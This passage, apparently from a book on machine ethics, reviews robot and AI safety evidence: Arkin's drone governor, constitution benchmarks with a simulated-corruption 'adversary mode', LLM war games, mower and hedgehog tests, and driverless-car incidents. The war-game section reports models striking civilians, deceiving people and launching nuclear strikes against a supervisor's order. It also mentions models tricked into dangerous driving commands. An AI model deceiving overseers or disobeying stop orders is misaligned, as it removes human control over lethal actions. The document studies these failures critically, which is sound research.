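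When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot left its route and got in its way. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) also describes a third trial, in which two stand-ins headed for the hole at once. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both three times, and neither 14 times.

The robot had no rule for choosing between two people in danger. It repeated its predictions every half second, and a small change in anyone's position could make the other rescue look better. As a result, it sometimes turned back and forth until it was too late to save either person.

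Nearly everyone would agree that saving either person is better than saving neither, even if philosophers could argue about which one to save. The robot failed this easy moral question 42% of the time by saving neither. Each of its half-second verdicts may have been reasonable, but together they made it dither between the two people, and testing one verdict at a time cannot detect that failure. Making the robot finish any rescue it starts would prevent most of the dithering, but the robot would then also continue when it had a good reason to switch.

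In a later experiment of the same kind, a robot watched a person walk towards one of two buttons and waved its arms if she was heading for the wrong one. To decide what to do, it predicted whether she or the robot would get a reward from each of five possible actions. The researchers then had the robot use the same predictions to compete with her. A machine that can work out how to help someone can also work out how to obstruct them, so its goals need as much protection from tampering as its weapons.

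Physical experiments like these were rare. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given real robots even limited moral principles, one of which was the rescue robot. The rest of the field consisted of theory and simulation, including the best-known design for an armed machine.

### A governor for an armed drone

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Arkin's team demonstrated a prototype in 2009 on a simulated drone, whose control software proposed to attack every enemy it identified. The governor then had to allow or block each attack:

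1. The drone's perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty.
2. The governor compares the certainty with a threshold that people set before the mission. Below the threshold, the drone may not fire, though it could move to get a better look.
3. The governor checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. It blocks the attack if any of them applies.
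4. It then checks the obligations. At least one has to require the attack, so an attack that is merely permitted does not go ahead.
5. It looks for the least harmful way to attack. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries different release positions and keeps the one with the least expected damage. If the damage is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon.
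6. If no weapon and position pass, it blocks the attack.

If any step fails, the weapon does not fire. To set the threshold in the second step, someone still has to decide how much worse a wrongful killing is than failing to fire on an enemy.

In the first published scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Suppose the perception software identifies them as combatants with 95% confidence and the mission requires 90%. The control software proposes an attack. The governor records that the drone has identified the target, that the target is a group of soldiers inside the zone where the drone may fire, and that it is close to a cultural landmark. The prohibition on attacks outside the zone does not apply, but the prohibition on attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark does, so the governor blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible.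 It does not go on to check the obligations or choose a weapon.

In the second, harder scenario, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. No prohibition applies at first, and one obligation requires the drone to attack convoys. The governor rejects release positions from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the flats. It finds one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and it lets the drone drop the bomb.

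The two scenarios treat nearby protected places differently. The soldiers could not be attacked because they were near the cemetery, but the convoy near the hospital could be, as long as the bombs would not damage the hospital. It would be odd for a cemetery to deserve more caution than a hospital full of patients. The difference seems to come from how the programmers worded the two rules, and the governor cannot detect that one of them may be badly worded.

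The decision about the taxi came from a small table that matched a target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5, to the collateral damage it would justify. A rating of 1 justified no damage, 2 low damage, 3 or 4 medium damage, and 5 even high damage. The convoy was rated 2. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration, and in an interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), Arkin says that a human assigns a target's military necessity. The governor therefore looks up a judgment about proportionality that people have already made. The governor itself only searches for a less harmful attack, which a computer could plausibly do faster and more thoroughly than a pilot.

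Arkin's team believed that machines would eventually be able to tell combatants from noncombatants accurately and estimate their own uncertainty in the confusion of battle, but they called this a major assumption. The demonstration didn't test it, because both scenarios began with a correctly identified enemy.

Much of the risk to civilians comes from that assumption. Suppose the perception software wrongly classes one civilian in 100 as a combatant, with a certainty above the threshold. A governor with perfect rules would still let the drone attack most of these civilians. It might block an attack on a farmer standing beside a mosque, but not on one in an open field. The same error would distort the search for the least harmful attack, because the governor would count misclassified bystanders as enemy casualties.

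The two scenarios are good evidence that the program follows its rules, but they provide no error rate. Arkin told Weng that the system was never meant for use in the field. He would restrict such weapons to narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, in high-intensity wars between states. He also kept machine learning out of the design because he feared that a robot would start to generalise about whom it could attack.

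Arkin's team later adapted the governor for a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, and the relationship may suffer when the carer can no longer read the patient's expressions. The robot's rules come from occupational therapy guides, and it steps in when, for example, one person starts shouting at the other. According to Arkin, the hard part is recognising when the patient is losing dignity, just as it was harder to give the drone perception than rules.

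### Robots with written constitutions

Arkin's team had to translate the law into formal logic. Language models can follow rules in ordinary English, so a designer can now write a "constitution" for a robot and put it at the start of the model's instructions. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much this helps. They named their benchmark ASIMOV, after the science fiction writer whose robots had to obey three laws.

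ASIMOV is a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a particular scene. The researchers began with frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that handles both text and images, suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as putting a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made it. Gemini then described several situations that fit the picture and wrote good, bad and neutral instructions for each. The situation matters because a demolition robot may have a good reason to pick up a chainsaw that a robot butler should leave alone. Other questions came from American hospitals' injury reports and from science fiction.

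Gemini wrote the instructions and also rules that would prevent the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The researchers combined these rules into constitutions, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with rules already included. People labelled 1,140 of the roughly 2.9 million instructions, and the scores measure agreement with those labels.

Another process amended the constitutions automatically. A language model invented a case in which a rule would give the wrong result, rewrote the rule to handle it, and repeated this several times. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot surgeon might refuse to make a cut that would save a patient's life. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

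Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, each in two modes. In the normal mode, Gemini judged whether an instruction violated the constitution. In the adversary mode, the researchers also told Gemini to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution, to test how much protection the written rules would give if the model itself were corrupted.

| Rules given to the model | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
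|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The top score of 84.3% is an average of the two modes. For a robot that nobody has tampered with, the more useful figure is 87.7%, compared with 83.6% for the same model without rules. The best constitution therefore removed about a quarter of the errors, but the model's answers still differed from people's on roughly one instruction in eight. With 1,140 labels, each score could be off by about two points in either direction, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

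Written rules made a much bigger difference in the adversary mode. Sermanet and colleagues point out that the comparison with no rules is unfair here, because a model without a constitution has to say whether an instruction is desirable, and the adversary prompt directly reverses its answer. But the longer constitutions also did better than the shorter ones. A malicious model would read a rule against leaving a fenced area the same way a well-meaning one would, but its reading of a rule to act like a good person would depend on what it thinks is good. The test also assumes that a corrupted model turns against people but still follows its constitution.

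Amendment made the generated rules work better but Asimov's work worse, possibly because "minimise harm" leaves more to the model's own judgment than "do not injure". Amendment also made the rules very long. The best constitution has about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and the robot would have to process it every time it checked an instruction. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%, which seems a better trade-off.

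In a live demonstration, the model judged over a video call what people proposed to do with a kitchen knife. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and objected to cutting a hand. On another occasion it forbade cutting the banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues don't count the egg as a failure because people disagree about eating animals. The refusal to allow cutting the banana shows that a model can recognise an object correctly and still misapply a sensible rule.

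They also tested constitutions as a second check on a model that had already been tricked. Other researchers had persuaded a model controlling a car to give dangerous commands, such as driving into a pedestrian. A separate model with a suitable constitution caught all seven dangerous commands in the test. A model without a constitution also caught all seven when it reasoned step by step and was told emphatically that the situation was real. However, a checker that misses up to about a third of such commands could plausibly catch seven in a row, and one that blocked everything would have scored just as well because the test included no safe commands. A second model is a reasonable precaution, but this test is too small to show how reliable it would be.

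### From noticing a danger to acting in time

Judging an instruction is easier than working out what to do, and a second version of the benchmark tested more of the steps between the two. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a case, based on a hospital report, in which a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury, estimate its severity, and predict what would happen if the robot pointed at the child and told the grandmother.

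Five people answered each question, and the researchers dropped cases where the answers differed too much. The test therefore consists mainly of cases people agree on, which matter most for safety. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written cases on average. Even the best models were less accurate at predicting the effects of an action. They were right 74% of the time about how it would change the risk, and 66% of the time about how severe the injury would be afterwards. A robot could therefore recognize that a child was in danger and still choose an action that didn't help.

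The models also recognised risks less accurately in short generated videos than in text. Accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less. When the models had to name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average. A person walks about a metre in that time, which could be the distance between a child and the top of a staircase.

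In a third part, each model was given the limits of its robot body and had to point to objects it could handle safely. For instance, each arm might be able to carry 10 kilograms, with both required for anything heavier. The models broke such limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had particular trouble judging whether an object would twist loose from a gripper.

The smaller models generally did worse than the large ones. For example, GPT-5-mini scored 20 points below GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury. This is a problem for machines without an operator, because a robot that has lost its radio link can use only the model it carries, which will usually be a small one. All the models did better when they had more time to reason, but a robot may not have that time if, for example, a child is walking towards the stairs. Training looks more promising. Jindal and colleagues taught models to reason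 about a robot's physical limits before answering, and the trained models outperformed all the leading ones on these tasks.

Those leading models dated from September 2025, and newer ones are better. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's robot model of July 2026 did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close, and let it continue only once the area was clear. That takes good recognition but almost no weighing of values, since stopping is nearly always the right response in that situation. This example supports the view that safety engineering can replace moral judgment in many household and factory robots. The model still makes timing errors, and was off by 0.96 seconds on average when locating the moment an event happened in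 a video, such as a cup becoming full.

A newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tests the plans that language models write for robots. On its measure of safety awareness, GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting scored 81.4%, while the later GPT-5.1 scored 54.5%, which is within the range of the open-source models. OpenAI had disclosed the same kind of safety training for both, so the training doesn't explain the gap, but a difference in how long the two models reasoned might. Anyone who replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 in a working robot would need to test its safety again.

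Recent tests also give the machine more choices than accepting or refusing an instruction. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google introduced with its July 2026 models, measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *EmbodiSafety* (2026), published in November, tests how a robot in trouble chooses between recovering by itself and letting a person take over. Both test deferral to people, which makes them more realistic than earlier tests for any robot that has somebody to ask.

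A good score on ASIMOV-Agentic would not show that a particular robot is fit for use. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing working robots, points out that the benchmark checks how a model behaves under test conditions, but does not certify the complete system or determine what a given robot may do at a given site. A model might correctly choose to stop for people but be installed in a robot whose brakes are too weak.

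### Language models as commanders

Researchers cannot ethically test a weapon by letting it choose whom to kill, so they study lethal decisions in war games. In most of these games, a language model plays the leader of a country, a very different role from that of a sentry at a gate. But the model still has to choose among actions, some of which are plainly unlawful, and deal with the consequences.

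In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, a single model played all six invented countries in an air war. On each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, and another program summarised the results for the next turn. Half the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that armies and civilians both rely on (such as bridges and power stations), and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

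Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian targets. He also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three real attacks from the previous ten years. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The last two columns of the table show the average expected number of civilian deaths for the strikes the models chose.

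| Model | Civilian strikes per crisis | Crises with at least one | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 66.7% | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 16.7% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some of the crises. Because there were so few crises, the only clear difference in the number of civilian strikes is between Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models' rate of attacks on civilian targets did not clearly differ between crises in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

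The models evidently followed the rule of distinction to some extent. In each crisis, six countries chose three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices. Choosing at random would have hit about 42 civilian targets, and even Llama 3.1 hit fewer than a tenth as many. But the models did not follow the rule well enough, since a commander who bombed a refugee camp once in 252 decisions would still be a war criminal.

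The civilian strikes were also clustered. Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90 per crisis amounts to 27 strikes, all in five of its 30 crises. If the same 27 had been scattered at random, nearly 60% of the crises would have contained at least one. Once one country attacks civilians, such attacks seem to continue, perhaps because the countries retaliate or because the model treats earlier attacks as a precedent. This clustering makes the problem easy to miss, since a tester who ran only five crises with Gemini 2.5 would have about a 40% chance of seeing no civilian strikes.

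The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on. Across all three, the expected deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Some of this increase might be defensible, because a railway station can become more important to an army during a war, and proportionality allows for that. This reasoning does not justify strikes on hospitals and refugee camps, which do not lose their protection just because a war has lasted two weeks. There was no human comparison group, and people may well grow more ruthless in a long war game too.

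Drinkall doesn't claim that each decision had a correct answer, and he treats the casualty figures as a way to compare models rather than as predictions. Half the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, although each country always had 15 other options. The three models were general-purpose and are now well out of date, and a version trained further for military use could behave differently.

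The fixed list also labelled every target, which makes the results look both worse and better than they should. With those labels, a simple filter of the kind Arkin proposed, containing five prohibitions, would have blocked every civilian strike in all 90 crises. But no model had to work out whether a building was a hospital, so all the civilian strikes came from bad choices about correctly identified targets. A real weapon would also make recognition errors, and the filter would not stop a strike on a hospital that the perception software had labelled as a barracks.

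Other war games suggest that the problem is not limited to three old models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a study by Rivera and colleagues, from which Drinkall adapted his method. All the models in that study escalated the conflict at first. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally took extreme steps, in some cases nuclear attacks.

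*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put newer models into simulated nuclear crises, describes a 2024 comparison of language models with national security experts. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. Wording has a similar effect in written moral tests.

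Models also seem to have distinct styles of play. In nearly 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, Google's Gemini exploited partners who cooperated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them. *AI Arms and Influence* found striking parallels in its simulated nuclear crises. But in Drinkall's simulations, Gemini attacked civilians least often. The model versions differed, but how ruthlessly a model plays against its rivals is not a safe guide to how it will treat civilians.

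A 2025 study of 12 models, also summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, bears most directly on human control. In its simulations, models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Some launched nuclear strikes after a supervisor had ordered them not to. Those models are old now, and a simulated order is only text in a prompt. But letting a machine refer its hardest decisions to a person makes sense only if it will obey the answer, so a weapon's testers would have to check its obedience separately from its judgment.

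## The record of household robots and driverless cars

Robot vacuums, robotic lawnmowers and driverless taxis have chosen their own movements around people and animals for years. Records of their behavior outside the laboratory are patchy for household robots and unusually detailed for cars.

### Vacuums, mowers and hedgehogs

Nobody seems to have counted how many pets robot vacuums hurt. Vorwerk's *What happens if my child or pet sits on the robot vacuum* tells owners to keep children and pets away from the machine, which leaves the judgment to the owner. That advice is hard to follow in a small flat, especially with a cat that likes to ride on the vacuum, as some do (*Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans*, 2024).

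Fear is probably a more common harm than injury, but accident statistics would not include it. *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare* (2026) cites a survey in which about 17% of dog owners said their dog reacted badly the first time it met a delivery robot.

Robotic lawnmowers move around a garden much as robotic vacuums move around a room, but they have blades. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) drove 18 models at dead hedgehogs of four sizes, each in three positions, for a total of 216 tests. No mower detected a hedgehog before touching it, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, and none detected the youngest animals at all. Some models never did any damage, and many mowers nudged the larger hedgehogs and turned away, but others drove over them and caused injuries ranging from small punctures to disembowelment.

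In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023), the team repeated the exercise with 19 models, some of them new. One mower turned away without touching the hedgehog, but drove over it when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect that the first time, the mower had detected a larger object in the background, such as their camera. The new models generally did less harm.

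These are failures of recognition. A vacuum can find obstacles by bumping into them because the bump does little harm, but a mower that works the same way treats everything as grass until it hits something. Since wounding a hedgehog is far worse than leaving a patch of lawn uncut, the mower should drive on only when it is almost certain that nothing is in its way.

The harmless mowers were no better than the others at recognising hedgehogs. In the 2021 tests, mowers did less damage if they had skid plates or pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit anything harder than grass. No single feature made a clear difference in 2023, so it is uncertain which designs help most. Even so, the results support van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who wanted lawnmowers to have guards instead of moral reasoning.

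Live hedgehogs might fare better or worse than dead ones. When researchers put 50 live hedgehogs in front of a mower without blades, some ran away, some stood rigid and half curled up, and some sniffed it, according to the University of Oxford's *Researchers develop hedgehog safety test for robotic lawnmowers* (2024). Only running away does much to protect a hedgehog from a mower that has to touch an animal to detect it.

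It is also unclear how many hedgehogs robotic mowers injure in real gardens. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) describes 370 cases of hedgehogs with cuts, at least 47% of which died. Robotic mowers are the only powered garden tools that Germans may use on Sundays, so if other tools caused most of the cuts, people should have found fewer fresh injuries on Sundays. Berger found no significant difference between days. This is consistent with the suspicion that robotic mowers cause the injuries, but it is weak evidence because the cases came from volunteers in a Facebook group and nobody had seen most of the accidents.

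Most of a robot mower's mistakes are minor, such as leaving a strip of grass uncut or nudging a flowerpot, but a few kill an animal. "Low-stakes" therefore describes its usual errors better than the machine as a whole. The label fits a robot vacuum better because a vacuum has no blades.

Rasmussen and colleagues propose a safety test with two sizes of dummy hedgehog and 60 trials for each. To earn a "safe" label, a mower must never do more than push the dummy. By the rule of three, a mower that passes all 60 trials with one size could still have a failure rate of up to 5%. At that rate, a hedgehog that met the mower on ten nights would have a 40% chance of at least one encounter worse than a push.

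Keeping robotic mowers indoors at night would protect hedgehogs without the mowers having to recognize them, because hedgehogs are mostly active after dark. Cologne, Leipzig and Munich already forbid robotic mowing at night, and German mayors have asked for a national ban, as Antena 3's *Primarii germani cer interzicerea pe timpul nopții a roboților de tuns iarba* reports. The government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposes a ban and prefers to inform owners and encourage natural gardens, according to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026).

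### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
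| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row amounts to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo's cars also had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They left out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. They did not correct the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments in this way.

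Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data, and its method has been through peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered the first 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has made its own comparison. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

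The institute's researchers counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little, because human drivers would be expected to have only about two crashes in the 555,000 miles Waymo had driven there.

Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better than its driving because a taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators of driverless cars and found that about half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only occupied cars were counted,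 so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. They can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, since its airbag figures are just as good and airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car could be much safer than the average driver without being safer than a careful one. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers only, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover.

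Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they reduce deaths, though the large fall in serious injuries makes it likely. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. At least one person has died in a crash with a Waymo car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of one, fell into the road and was hit by another car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Even if that were the only death, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none about one time in five. This calculation is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

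### A woman and a cat under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to move out of traffic. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that a camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

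Recognition failed first, which led the car to apply the wrong norm. It pulled over, which is sensible after a scraped door but terrible when someone is under the car. The last step, deciding whether to act or refrain, also failed. The car had just been in a collision and had lost track of a pedestrian who had been right in front of it, and staying put would only have blocked a lane for a while. The engineers thought an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash.

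Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that an early report to NHTSA had left out the dragging. Such omissions could also affect the crash statistics, because operators write the descriptions in the federal files. Jang used a language model to determine from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Jang therefore relied on the points of contact.

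On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away after picking up passengers. Security footage that the *New York Times* published in December showed that the cat had gone under the front of the car while it was stopped, and that a woman was crouching beside the car and trying to coax the cat out when the car drove off.

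Waymo's short statement leaves unclear whether the sensors missed the cat or the software lost track of it once it was out of sight. Either would be a failure of recognition. A human driver might not have seen the cat either, but would probably have wondered why a woman was crouching beside the car. Working that out takes common sense about what people are doing, which Sharkey expected weapons to lack. Waiting would have delayed the passengers by a few seconds. Waymo's injury figures omit the cat's death because they count only people.

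### Stopped school buses

By January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about two dozen cases of Waymo's driverless cars failing to stop properly for school buses, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. This rule should be easy for a driverless car to follow, since it is clear and leaves nothing to weigh. None of the cases ended in a collision. In one, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it and while the student was still in the road, according to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted in *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (Republic World, 2026).

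Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct the software. It also met with the district to review data on different light patterns. This suggests that the cars were failing to recognise an active signal, although they may instead have recognised it and failed to apply the rule.

In another case, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, as reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

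The car was right to stop and defer to a human assistant when it was uncertain, but the assistant then made the recognition error. Deferral is supposed to catch a machine's mistakes, but here it introduced one. A designer could require the car to stay stopped whenever its cameras still show an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says. That would prevent this mistake, but it would also leave the car stuck whenever the cameras were wrong and the assistant was right.

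Six vehicles passed that bus, including the Waymo. Human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, and Waymo is confident that its cars do better, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo may be right, but the two totals don't show it, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group met. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week across the country, but doesn't say how many of those buses had their signals on.

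It is also unclear how well the repair worked. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 to find out, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The agency says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is some evidence against the repair, but the total is not public, and a growing fleet had many more months to encounter school buses after the update than in the autumn before it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

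### When every car asks at once

According to Waymo, its cars choose their own actions but can contact a remote assistant for information when a situation is unusual or hard to interpret. The cars therefore do not drive entirely without an operator, and the assistants deserve some of the credit for the cars' good crash record.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic. Lung and Carlson attribute this to confusion about the missing lights. Waymo gave a more specific explanation a few days later. Its software already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that they created a backlog, and some cars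 waited in the road for an answer.

Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 2,400 requests an hour. If each car sends one request an hour, the assistants are idle more than half the time. But suppose the lights go out and each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. The cars would send 10,000 requests an hour if they never had to wait. Since the assistants can answer only 2,400, each car gets an answer about every 25 minutes and is stopped for about 19 of them.

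The harm caused by waiting for a person's decision therefore depends on how many other machines are waiting too. A designer who measured that harm on an ordinary day would greatly underestimate it for a power failure. Stopping is a fairly safe default for one car at a junction, but a hundred stopped cars can hold up an ambulance.

In this case, the cars recognised the dark traffic lights and had a suitable rule for them. They went wrong in the last step, by waiting for confirmation that they mostly did not need. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that it would give the cars information about power failures so that they could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but people will no longer check some of the decisions they would have checked before.

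Hiring more assistants would help too, though a company would have to pay many of them to sit idle until the next emergency. An army with a thousand weapons and a few dozen supervisors would have the same problem, and an enemy could deliberately cause a rush by creating many doubtful targets at once.

### Crash rates as evidence of judgment

Much of Waymo's advantage comes from avoiding crashes that a sober, attentive driver could also avoid by following the rules. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and two injury crashes involving no other road user, compared with an expected 72. A driving system that keeps to the speed limit and is never drunk or distracted can achieve much of this reduction without weighing one person's interests against another's.

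Jang's results also suggest that driverless cars are cautious. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was standing still at the moment of impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. The driverless cars were evidently good at stopping, or at least at not hitting other vehicles. The IIHS researchers also found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven ones, so this caution does not seem to have caused extra crashes from behind.

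Caution can result from a moral judgment that the designers make in advance. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran out between two cars in a queue, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Once she appeared, the outcome depended on fast perception and good brakes. The moral question had come earlier, when the software set the car's speed for passing a row of cars that might be letting out children. A slower car would have hurt her less or missed her, but it would have delayed everyone behind it. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that its designers usually balance safety against delay well.

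The crash record provides much less evidence about unusual situations. It contains hardly any dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine, partly because a cautious car seldom gets into them. Rare errors of judgment also have little effect on the average. If a company's cars dragged one pedestrian in 271 million miles, its serious-injury rate would rise by less than 0.004 per million miles. Many bad choices never enter the crash figures because they don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus when no child steps out.

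A better measure of judgment would be how often a car does the right thing per 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses, dark traffic lights or people crouching beside it. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could probably calculate some of these rates already. People would have to agree on the right action in each case, as they already do for a stopped school bus.

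## The record of weapons that select their own targets

No army publishes anything like Waymo's crash figures for weapons that select their own targets. Outsiders know about these weapons mostly from wreckage and from claims by warring parties and drone sellers.

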